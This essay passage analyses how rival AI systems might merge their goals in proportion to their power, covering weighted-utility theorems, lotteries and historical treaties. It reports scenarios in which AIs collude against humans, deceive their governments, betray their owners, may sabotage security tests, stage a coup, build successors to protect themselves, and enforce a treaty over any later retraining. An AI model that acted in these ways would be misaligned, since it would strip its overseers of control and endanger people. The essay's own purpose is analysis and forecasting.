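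More detailed data could help. The project *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?* set out to code the content of 416 negotiated settlements between pairs of states. Its researchers argue that earlier data sets recorded whether states negotiated but not whether they resolved what they were fighting over, and that studies limited to wars omit the many agreements that ended a dispute before it became a war. They say they are still cleaning the data. Even with complete data on terms, researchers would need good estimates of strength to calculate the gap in Powell's model.

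Research on civil wars has also begun to pay more attention to the content of peace agreements. *A substantive approach to peace* (2025) focuses on the issues that rebel groups raised rather than on how the parties negotiated, and *Forecasting Peace Agreement Content* (2026) tests how well the course of the fighting predicts what an agreement will contain. Accurate predictions would suggest that negotiators already write the balance of power into their agreements. They would also make it harder to tell whether peace lasts because of the terms or because of the balance of power behind them.

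## How AI systems might merge their objectives by power

In Powell's model, two states that divide a territory both survive and can fight over it later. Rival AIs that complete a value handshake leave only a successor, so they have to write their relative strength into its design as a set of numbers. Nobody has carried out such a merger. The literature on it consists of invented scenarios and mathematical results about simplified agents, and neither is evidence of what real AIs would do.

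### Adding two utility functions

The usual proposal is for the successor to maximize

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the utility functions of the original systems and the merger weights, w₁ and w₂, add up to 1. Suppose one plan scores 10 for Scott Alexander's paperclip system and 2 for his thumbtack system, while another scores 4 and 9. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor prefers the first plan by 6.8 to 6. With equal weights, it prefers the second by 6.5 to 6.

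The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for adding utilities in this way. He assumed that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, maximizes expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the group is also indifferent between two options whenever every member is, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties that build a machine to act for both. The parties want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy could make one party better off without making the other worse off. Critch shows that if they hold the same beliefs about the world, the machine can achieve this only by maximizing some weighted sum of their utilities.

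The proof is easiest to see on a graph where each possible policy is a point, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The machine can also toss a biased coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow permanently, so it can reach any point on the straight line between them. The region it can reach therefore has no dents, so every point on its outer edge has a straight line through it that touches the region without cutting into it. The weights on the two parties' utilities determine the slope of that line.

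This leaves the choice of weights open. As Critch points out, a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. The ignored party would refuse the deal if it expected to do better without one, which for two hostile AIs might mean going to war. Relative strength affects the bargain by changing how well each party would do without a deal, and the theorem does not cover this.

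The weights also mean little until both scores are on a common scale. If the paperclip system multiplied all its scores by ten, its preferences would stay the same, but a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 would in effect become 15 to 1. The parties could agree to score getting nothing as 0 and getting everything as 1. This scale is a convention, and a party that did badly under it could reasonably ask for another.

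### Why 60-40 weights need not give 60-40 shares

Let x be the paperclip system's share of the universe, and suppose that both systems value every additional bit of territory equally. With 60-40 weights, the successor maximizes

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)

which equals 0.4 + 0.2x. This keeps rising as x rises, so the successor gives the paperclip system everything. A weight of 0.4 is worth nothing to the thumbtack system here, because each star system adds more to the total when it goes to paperclips.

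The result changes if each system values additional territory less the more it already has. With logarithms, the successor maximizes

0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x)

At the maximum, a little more territory must be worth the same to both sides, so 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6. The shares match the weights only in cases like this. Square roots give a result between the two.

| Value of a share x | Paperclip share with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Paperclip share with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 |
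|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 100% |
| √x | 69% | 52% |
| ln x | 60% | 51% |

Changing the weights can also make no difference over a wide range. In the earlier example, 60 star systems suited paperclips and 40 suited thumbtacks, and each could yield 2 units of the product it suited or 1 of the other. If each unit counts as one point of utility, any paperclip weight between one-third and two-thirds gives 120 units of paperclips and 80 of thumbtacks, so it would not matter whether two AIs agreed on 0.55 or 0.65. But at 0.67 the successor switches the other 40 star systems to paperclips, which gives 160 units of paperclips and no thumbtacks.

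Two AIs that want a division proportional to their power should bargain over the results they expect, then look for weights on their objectives that produce those results. If each unit of territory is worth the same to both AIs, however much they already hold, no weights will do this reliably. Unequal weights give one side everything, and with equal weights every split scores the same, so maximizing the weighted sum cannot single out a 60-40 split.

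### Drawing the weights by lottery

One proposed solution is to bargain over the odds of a lottery that sets the successor's weights. In the 60-40 case, the successor would have a 60% chance of starting with weights that favor paperclips and a 40% chance of starting with weights that favor thumbtacks. It would then give the whole universe to the favored goal. On average, the goals would receive 60% and 40% of the universe, and a system that values all territory equally considers a 60% chance of everything as good as a certain 60%.

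The lottery has the same odds as the war in Alexander's thought experiment, without the destruction. It also leaves the loser with nothing, so the loser has a strong reason to back out after the draw. In Critch's model, the machine makes the draw before it receives any information about the world, and the result is final. That would stop the loser from backing out only if both parties had already handed over control.

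A lottery suits only parties that don't mind risk. A system with logarithmic utility would reject any lottery that gave it some chance of nothing, because the logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero. Such a system doesn't need a lottery, since the ordinary weighted sum already gives it a definite share. For the cases in between, Critch suggests altering the utility functions so that each extra bit of territory counts for slightly less than the last. Weights close to equal could then produce a 60-40 split, though this would slightly distort what the parties wanted.

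### When the parties disagree about the facts

Everything so far assumes that both parties expect the same things to happen. Critch's main result is that when their expectations differ, a successor with fixed weights is generally not Pareto optimal. To be Pareto optimal, a successor has to judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and shift weight toward the party whose beliefs better predict what the successor observes.

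In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could have the robot give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split.

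No robot with fixed weights can do this. Bob always gets the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one-third, and Alice always gets it if her weight is above two-thirds. For weights in between, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever color it sees.

When the successor observes something, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to that observation. If the paperclip and thumbtack systems start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and had given the observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their new weights are 0.48 and 0.08.

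| | Paperclip system | Thumbtack system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability it gave to the observation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| New weight, after rescaling to add up to 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The ratio has gone from 1.5:1 to 6:1, and a second observation of the same kind would raise it to 24:1. The systems gave the opposite observation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If the successor had observed that instead, the products would have been 0.12 and 0.32, and the weaker party would have had 73% of the weight.

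Both systems can want this arrangement because each expects to win the bet. The paperclip system expects its weight to average 0.74 after the observation, up from 0.6. The thumbtack system expects its weight to average 0.61, up from 0.4. They can't both be right, since the weights must add up to 1.

That is also the best reason to doubt whether Pareto optimality is the right goal here. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get only 15 each from their bet, when they could have had 20 each by sharing. The bet looks good to both of them only because at least one is badly mistaken. But two AIs have no neutral party to tell them which of them is mistaken, and each would expect to do worse by refusing the bet.

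The result means that in a division by power, relative strength might fix only the starting weights. A system that negotiated a 60% weight could lose nearly all of it through a run of bad predictions, even if nobody broke the agreement. Alexander's two AIs agree about who would win a war, but either could still lose weight this way, because they could disagree about anything else the successor might observe.

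The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The parties must know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. Critch concedes that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, since Alice might then give up some weight in return for his information. The parties also have reasons to lie. Alice could exaggerate how well she would do without a deal, and either party could misreport beliefs or overstate how much a decision matters to them. Japan's secret minimum at the Washington naval conference was valuable for a similar reason. Finally, the model assumes that the machine is clearly separate from its surroundings. This assumption fails if other agents can copy or simulate the machine, and Critch warns that the parties might then unwittingly build a machine that is open to extortion.

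### Three imagined mergers

Scenario writers have tried to describe how AIs might reach such a deal. AI 2027 has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and AI Futures Project later published the scenario in which three AIs divide the universe outside Earth. In all three stories, the AIs build a successor called Consensus-1.

| | AI 2027, race ending | AI 2027, slowdown ending | AI Futures Project |
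|---|---|---|---|
| Who bargains | Agent-5 (American) and DeepCent-2 (Chinese), both hostile to humans | Safer-4, which serves its American owners, and DeepCent-2, which is hostile | Elara-3, which serves the United States, and the hostile Deep-2 and Agent-4 |
| What each side gets | A compromise between the two AIs' goals, with no stated shares | Most of space for Safer-4, the rest for DeepCent-2 | 25% of space for Elara-3, 50% for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4 |
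| What secures compliance | Staged replacement of chips under international monitoring | New chips that can run only Consensus-1 | Mass shutdowns of computing power, then new chips that can run only Consensus-1 |
| What humans know | Neither government knows of the real deal | The White House knows everything, China only a false version | The highest levels of the US government know, the other governments do not |

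The race ending comes closest to a value handshake. The two AIs have somewhat different goals but first agree to support each other against humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, which speeds up construction of the robots and factories both AIs want. Their later proposal for a common successor looks like the end of an arms race.

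In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray its Chinese owners. Safer-4 gets the larger share of space because it and its American partners are stronger. AI 2027 adds in a note that the AIs set the exact shares by something more like a game-theoretic calculation than a negotiation, but gives no formula. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few more percent of space. A peaceful, AI-assisted coup follows in about 2030.

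In AI 2027, American diplomats warn China's leaders that DeepCent-2 is probably deceiving them and supply tests that China can run in its own data centers. The tests find nothing wrong, but DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security there and may have sabotaged the tests. Lie detectors would not help either, since China could trust neither an American one nor one that its own AIs had built.

In both scenarios with stated shares, Consensus-1 mainly enforces a partition by keeping each AI to its part of space. The percentages are therefore shares of territory, and the successor doesn't need to add up the parties' utilities. AI Futures Project compares it to a government that people accept because it will stop their neighbors from stealing. This arrangement is much closer to a treaty with a very strong enforcer than to Wei Dai's weighted average.

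The AI Futures division is also far from proportional to the odds of winning. Shortly before the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a takeover at 10%, yet they receive 75% of space. They get this much because they control drones, missiles and biological weapons and are willing to use them, while Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths. Power does affect how Agent-4 and Deep-2 divide their share. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and is trusted by the Chinese leadership, which is much stronger than any government that runs Agent-4.

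Compliance in that scenario initially requires the countries to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips, because inspectors can check both by eye. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total. Factories need nearly a year to make enough of the special chips for Consensus-1 to run on most of the world's AI hardware.

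In the slowdown ending, both sides replace their chips at about the same rate and can start with the most important ones, so that either side would lose a lot by breaking the deal, even early on. They do not need to find every old chip, as long as Consensus-1 runs on a large majority of the hardware in both countries.

Three stories end with the same device, but they are not independent evidence for it. The main writer of the AI Futures scenario took Consensus-1 from AI 2027 after trying two other endings and having problems with both, and does not know whether this reflects a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination. AI 2027 compares guessing such systems' strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and describes its slowdown ending as a forecast that its writers do not recommend.

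### Whether the goals can be merged at all

In a long response to AI 2027, Gatlen doubts that two AIs could combine their values in practice. A neural network stores its goals in the same billions of numerical settings as everything else it has learned, and nobody knows how to isolate those goals. Gatlen estimates a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. Gatlen calls this an intuition, and the precision of such estimates deserves little weight, but the difficulty of extracting values is real.

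Two AIs might be able to merge without writing down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that score outcomes, and train a successor on a weighted average of the two outputs. They would still have to agree on the scale of each output, because a network that gives high scores to all its preferred outcomes would otherwise count for more than its weight suggests. Checking for that requires understanding how the network works. AIs whose goals were easy to isolate might gain an advantage over other AIs because they could merge.

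An AI may also lack a clear set of goals to merge. In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-4 finds that it has conflicting drives and cannot easily tell which are its real goals. It postpones the question by building Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Two systems in that position could agree to protect each other, but it is hard to see which goals they would weight by power in a merged objective.

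Even if the engineering worked, the weaker AI might not trust the result. Gatlen compares it to a used-car buyer. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, and a weaker AI that cannot check the successor's design would demand a larger share to make up for the risk of being tricked. The stronger AI might refuse to give up that much. This seems the most serious objection to AI 2027's version of the merger. Replacing chips in stages protects each side if the other stops halfway, but if the stronger side has hidden a flaw in the design, every new chip brings the weaker side closer to defeat.

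The stronger AI might hesitate too. Gatlen thinks Agent-4 would delay building even its own successor, Agent-5, until it was sure that Agent-5 shared its goals, and gives Agent-4 only a 7% chance of solving that problem in the month the story allows. The AIs in AI Futures Project's scenario go ahead when they are just "fairly certain" that Consensus-1 will honor their deal, and they can only wait after installing it.

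Gatlen suggests that two AIs might prefer to hold a lottery to decide which of them to delete. Suppose open conflict had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving its Chinese rival in control. They could agree to delete the Chinese AI with 80% probability and Agent-5 with 20%. This keeps the odds at four to one and doubles each side's chance of survival, without requiring them to merge their goals. But they would still have to trust each other to carry out the deletion, because no stronger third party exists to do it.

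AI 2027 acknowledges that it largely assumes these difficulties away. It treats the design of a common successor as easy once researchers have solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend, because a method that can bind an AI to a company's rules could also bind it to a treaty. That is plausible, but it makes the case for merging only as strong as the case that somebody will solve alignment first and that both sides will be able to verify it.

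### What the United States and China have agreed

The actual agreements between the United States and China on AI fall far short of creating a common successor. The two governments held their first official dialogue on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it made no meaningful progress because the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to US export controls on chips.

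When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state groups. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) calls this a significant outcome that received little attention. But on 3 September, Xiao still counted the Geneva meeting as the last official dialogue in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

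As officials have described them, neither the dialogue nor the protocol would divide computing power between the two countries or commit either to a shared system.

Some researchers want a much stronger agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a recommendation that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a new scenario from the AI 2027 team, describes such a deal. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries in this scenario ban runaway improvement in AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The plan aims to keep the process reversible, whereas Consensus-1, in AI 2027's slowdown ending, puts its treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it.

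## Whether the record of treaties applies to a permanent AI merger

The AIs in a value handshake would replace themselves with a shared successor, which none of the main signatories to the seven historical settlements did. The table compares the settlements and their implications for a merger.

| Settlement | Measure of power | Main excluded parties | Revision procedure | Years in force | What ended the main terms |
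|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress of Vienna | Inhabitants, armies on the ground, possible coalitions | Poles, Belgians, Italians | None in writing; the great powers had to consent | 1815 to 1859–1871 (44–56) | Wars in Italy and Germany |
| China's unequal treaties | Victory in war | People of Hong Kong and Taiwan | No general one | 1842–1943 (101) | Negotiation, after Japan had overrun the treaty ports |
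| Japan's unequal treaties | Foreign naval strength | The Japanese public | Talks on a year's notice after July 1872 | 1858–1911 (53) | Negotiation, then expiry |
| Treaty of Versailles | Victory in war; war damage for shares of reparations | People of Germany's colonies | Advice from the League; new payment plans | 1920–1936 (16) | Negotiation over payments; German breach of the military terms |
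| Washington naval ratios | Tons of warships, finished and unfinished | People of Guam and the Philippines | Two years' notice, effective from the end of 1936 | 1922–1936 (14) | Japan's lawful withdrawal |
| Percentages agreement and Yalta | Position of armies, wartime losses, geography | Nations of Eastern Europe | None | Spheres of influence, 1945–1989 (44) | Soviet leaders' refusal to use force |
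| Security Council and IMF | Wartime rank; income, trade and reserves | Colonies and, at first, defeated states | Council: amendments that five states can veto. IMF: reviews every five years | Since 1945 (81 so far) | Still in force |

In all seven settlements, the negotiators set the shares using whatever they could count or see, rather than an estimate of each side's chance of winning a war. Each settlement also decided something important for people who had no say in it.

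Some lopsided terms lasted a long time. Those imposed on China lasted a century, while the naval ratios, which gave Japan a larger share than its industry could have won in an arms race, lasted 14 years. But China was weak for most of that century, so its terms may have matched its strength better than they appear to. Seven cases this different can't establish that any one type of division lasts longest.

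The signatories of these treaties nearly always survived as separate states. A government that disliked its share could wait, grow stronger, find allies or withdraw. The parties to a completed merger could do none of these things, so the historical record has different implications for them.

### When no separate powers remain

Changes in relative strength, such as the rise of Prussia and Germany's recovery after 1919, helped end several of the settlements. In Powell's model, a fixed share risks war when it differs too much from a party's chance of winning. After a value handshake, the paperclip and thumbtack systems no longer exist, so neither can outgrow its share.

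This argument is good when applied to a completed merger that holds all the power. It does not cover the period before completion, when either side could still pull ahead, or a third power that stayed outside the merger. It also depends on the successor keeping its goals. The Soviet Union could still have crushed Poland in 1989, but its leaders no longer wanted to. A successor whose goals drifted could likewise stop making thumbtacks even if no one had lost a war.

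*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes how a dominant power might prevent such drift, using a method from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The power would write a constitution and build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, whose goal was to enforce it. It would give this AGI authority over military and police machines, and store copies in several places in case one was destroyed. As the working systems learned and changed, the original copy could check whether they still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

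One objection is that no past regime has achieved anything this permanent. Forethought replies that past rulers died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and faced new inventions and foreign rivals. Advanced technology might remove all of these sources of change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot, which shows that a long period of change can end, but is no evidence that ours will end soon.

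The method also depends on reliably giving an AI a goal and reading its goals from its internal settings, which nobody can yet do. Checking later systems against the original copy would preserve any flaw in that copy.

### Resentment without the means to act

Many people hated the settlements that bound them but were too weak to overturn them alone, as the Hungarians were after the First World War. If resentment can undo a settlement only when the resentful are strong enough to act, a merger that left everyone else powerless could last indefinitely even if nobody outside it accepted it.

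Resentment weakened some settlements by changing the minds of the people who were supposed to enforce them, as it did with British voters after Versailles. An AI built to enforce a fixed bargain would not depend on voters, and its designers need not give it a conscience. In this respect, a merger could be more durable than any treaty, which gives the people it excludes more reason to fear it.

The subjects might not even feel resentment. Forethought thinks the population of a future dictatorship would probably endorse its ruler, because the ruler would have designed it to. Most new beings would probably be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's. Every subject would then see the regime as legitimate, and a ruler who knew that none would ever rebel would not need a secret police.

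The philosopher John Rawls had a stricter standard for legitimacy in a democracy. According to *John Rawls* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people whom the law coerces must be able to endorse the basic political arrangements freely, not because they are dominated, manipulated or kept uninformed. A population designed to approve of its rulers fails this test even if its approval is sincere.

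### Rawls on treaties and principles

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) uses a treaty between two rival states as his model of a *modus vivendi*. The states choose terms that neither would gain by breaking, and both know this. Each complies out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties, but is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Religious toleration in the sixteenth century was similar. Catholics and Protestants both thought rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so neither could be trusted to keep tolerating the other after becoming dominant.

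Rawls uses the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people accept the same principles of justice for different moral reasons. One person may support toleration because her religion teaches it, and another because he values individual freedom. Rawls's test is whether each group would still support the principles if it became dominant.

A division by power is a clear example of a *modus vivendi*. The paperclip system accepts a 60% share because it has a 60% chance of winning, and it would want more if its chance rose to 90%. The merger removes the system before its strength can change, so nobody learns whether it would have kept to the agreement, but this doesn't give it a better reason to accept 60%.

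Two AIs might instead agree on principles, depending on their goals. Rawls doubted that even utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total or average welfare, could reliably support such a consensus, because restricting some people's liberties might increase overall welfare. An AI that values only paperclips has even less reason to accept a principle that would result in fewer paperclips. AIs with something closer to human morality might agree on principles, but they might then see no reason to give the stronger AI's goals more weight.

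Rawls may also have underestimated how well self-interest can sustain cooperation. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* uses formal models of democracy to argue that a *modus vivendi* among citizens can be robustly stable, because prudent people can cooperate in ways that Rawls expected only from people with moral motives. This is plausible for a democracy, where the losers of one election have reason to keep the system because they may win the next. But the weaker party to a permanent merger has no later chance to win, so it lacks this reason to keep the arrangement.

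### Mistakes that nobody could correct

States sometimes corrected terms that were wrong from the start or had become outdated, such as Germany's reparations bill and the IMF's original quotas. A permanent merger would prevent a party that became stronger from reopening the bargain, but it would also prevent both parties from correcting a mistake, such as misjudging the odds of a war or choosing weights that produced shares neither had expected.

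A defender of permanence can reply that historical revisions usually followed shifts in power, as the end of foreign courts in China did. A weaker AI might therefore prefer a permanent 40% to a revisable 40% that its partner could later reduce. That preference seems right if the weaker AI has good reason to think 40% is the correct figure and the successor will deliver it. A revision procedure is worth more to it the less sure it is of either.

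Another defense of early commitment is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China are about to enter an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress. Each has 10 units of resources. Without a deal, the winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both countries value every tenfold increase equally, so a rise from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as a rise from 100 to 1,000. If each has an even chance of winning, it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

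The same assumptions give the following results at other odds:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,017 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A side that is almost certain to win has little reason to share. Until then, the shares need not closely follow each side's strength. A side with a 90% chance of winning would still prefer an equal split to the gamble, and Forethought estimates that this holds up to a chance of about 92%.

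These results depend on both sides caring less about each additional unit of resources. A system that valued every paperclip equally would demand about 90% of the resources if it had a 90% chance of winning. Unless fighting used up or destroyed resources, it would also lose nothing on average by waiting to see who won.

Even where the argument works, it supports agreeing early but does not require an agreement that can never be corrected. Forethought suggests that parties could declare their deal void if a specified future AI model judged that they had made it unwisely, given what they could have known at the time. Regretting the result would not be enough, since someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but has not made a mistake. In a merger, though, the original parties would no longer exist to take back their resources. The successor would have to change its own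 weights, unless someone had kept copies of the original systems.

### The incentive to arm and threaten first

The treaty record applies most directly to the period before a merger, when the AIs would still be separate powers, as states are. If their shares depend on their strength, each has a reason to build it up before the merger. The Boxer indemnity and the Washington ratios both gave more to powers that had already spent heavily on their forces.

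Arming to win a larger share can be very wasteful. Suppose two AIs will divide 100 units in proportion to what each has spent on weapons. If one spends 25 units, the other also does best by spending 25. Each then gets 50 units but is only 25 better off, and half of the total has gone into weapons they never use. Both would do better if neither armed, but then either could claim all 100 units by building a single weapon.

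Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) focuses on a related danger, extortion. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. The animals suffer if he refuses, and if he agrees, Alice spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Both people gain from an ordinary trade, but here Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

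Forethought thinks threats like this could ruin futures in which groups with different values bargain. On many moral views, bad things matter more than good ones, and they may also take fewer resources to produce. Even a few threats, if carried out, could therefore destroy most of the future's value. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who will. Forethought says it has not studied the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about such threats can make them more likely.

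Permanence would make successful extortion worse. A state that signs under threat may escape the terms when the threat fades, as China eventually did. A merged AI would keep serving the extortionist's goals long after the extortionist no longer existed.

Someone who favors dividing by power can answer that the strong may fight if a rule ignores their strength. This serious point explains why the incentive to arm is hard to avoid, but it does not remove that incentive.

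Negotiators could reduce the incentive to arm by counting only the strength each side had before talks began. Hughes tried something similar with battleships, but the navies then competed in cruisers. An AI that expected a merger could also arm long before anyone proposed one. The parties might agree to count only each side's chance of winning and ignore its ability to cause destruction, but a party that could credibly threaten destruction would have little reason to accept that rule.

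### Humans, weaker AIs and later generations

Humans without a strong AI on their side could be worse off than most of the people excluded from earlier settlements. Russia and Prussia could use their new Polish subjects as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them some reason to keep those subjects alive and reasonably content. AIs and robots could fill those roles instead. Many excluded peoples also outlasted the settlements made without them. Poland regained its independence in 1918, and Japanese rule in Korea ended in 1945. Humans would have no such chance in AI 2027's race ending, where nearly all of them die.

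Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for computer chips. These smaller countries could therefore bargain for a say early in an intelligence explosion. They would lose this leverage if the leading powers learned to make the equipment themselves.

An AI too weak to win a war or do much damage would receive almost nothing from a division by power. This could affect a very large number of beings. The philosopher William MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can multiply faster than humans and live in more environments. In *Better Futures* (2025), he warns that early decisions about their rights could be hard to undo, and admits that he has no good answer to what those rights should be. Digital beings would be property, as software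 is now, if humans kept all the power, but they would soon control politics through their numbers if each had a vote.

Later generations cannot take part in the bargain. Forethought observes that much past moral progress came from people who protested and organized on their own behalf, which chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do. Former colonies could demand more seats on the Security Council after independence, but beings designed to be content with the merger's weights would never ask for a change.

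The strong could instead care about the weak for the weak's own sake. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence, so people should aim for healthy unequal relationships, like that between parent and child. A good parent's care does not depend on the child's ability to fight back. But children usually grow up to be their parents' equals, while humans might depend on far more capable AIs forever.

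### Delay

The parties could wait before dividing anything permanently. Forethought favors slowing the intelligence explosion if possible and delaying several decisions that might be hard to reverse, including the large-scale use of resources in space. Waiting would give both sides time to learn what they want and to test whether a successor would deliver it.

How delay affects the stronger party depends on whether its lead is growing. If it expects to fall behind, delay reduces the share it can demand, so it may insist on settling now or even attack. If it expects to pull further ahead, it may welcome delay, but then the weaker party has a reason to refuse. The two can most easily agree to wait if both expect their relative strength to stay about the same, or if an agreement can hold it steady.

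Forethought argues that even a leading country has a reason to cooperate. The economy after superintelligence could be so large that a country that values each additional unit of wealth less than the last should much prefer a guaranteed 80% of it to an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing. But that country might then want to make its 80% permanent immediately, before its lead could shrink.

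### Expiry and review dates

Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought similarly recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AIs have performed a set amount of computation. Its main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The members began with interim agreements and started to negotiate definitive ones after five years, which took effect four years later. Starting with temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

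The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible.

The members of both arrangements remained separate states, so they could renegotiate. An AI merger could expire only if somebody stored copies of the original systems, protected them from tampering, and gave them enough resources to start again. The stronger party might refuse an expiry date because its 60% would be secure only until then, and because it would be preserving a rival that might do better in the next negotiation.

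An expiry date could also lead both parties to repeat the wasteful buildup that came before the first deal. Forethought warns that they might race for a stronger position as the date approached, which could cause the original deal to break down. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that people could spend enormous resources competing for influence when an agreement came up for renewal. A review that could change each party's weight by only a few percentage points would leave less to compete for, but it would also correct only small mistakes.

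Temporary terms can become permanent too. Legislators may win over opponents of a law by promising a serious review later, as JOLT Digest notes, but the review may miss critical information or the political situation may change. A weaker AI that accepted a poor share in return for a promised review would run the same risk. It would be safer if the parties had agreed on the review's criteria in advance.

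### Guaranteed minimum shares

The parties could instead promise everyone a minimum share, including those who could not win one by force. They might have to give up very little to do this if some groups' goals are easy to satisfy. Forethought imagines a majority that wants a good society by ordinary standards and a smaller group that wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the smaller group all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

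A stronger party with logarithmic utility would lose no more utility by going from the whole universe to 99% of it than by going from 10% to 9.9%. A system that values every paperclip equally and gave up the same 1% would have 1% fewer paperclips forever, and it has no selfish reason to accept that loss for someone who can neither help nor harm it. The weak would have a better chance of obtaining a guarantee of this 1% before anyone knew who would be strongest, because any party might turn out to need it.

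The parties would also have to decide who was entitled to a share. If every AI received one, an AI could make a million copies of itself to collect a million shares. A guaranteed minimum share of resources would not stop other parties from using theirs in ways that the share's owner considered terrible, so the guarantee might also have to ban some uses.

People can also lose what they receive. In the 1990s the Russian government gave each citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. To prevent similar mistakes, Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10%. Two AIs could follow a similar rule by merging control of only a tenth of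 their resources. The stronger AI might object that this left nine-tenths of its rival's power intact.

### Partition instead of a merger

Under a partition, both systems survive and keep their own territory. They can trade, renegotiate or learn from each other's mistakes. Forethought thinks even two separate systems could allow comparison and healthy competition, while a single ruler could impose one set of values and leave nobody a way out.

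The main drawback for the stronger party is living beside a rival that might catch up. Forethought suggests that the two sides could retaliate against small violations and grow in proportion, so that neither could ever win decisively. Each would have to observe the other's strength well enough to notice a violation before it became decisive, and value future cooperation more than a quick gain. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses so that the United States and the Soviet Union remained vulnerable to each other. A stronger AI might have to leave itself open to attack in the same way, and it could reasonably consider that too great a risk.

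Partition can also waste resources that a shared system would use for both goals at once. In Forethought's example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could create a society of people who were both blissful and wise, which each group might like almost as much as having all the resources to itself. But two groups that worship different gods cannot combine their worship. Similarly, one piece of metal cannot be both a paperclip and a thumbtack, and trade could capture most of the benefit of making each where it is easiest. The stronger system's best reason to reject partition is therefore probably security.

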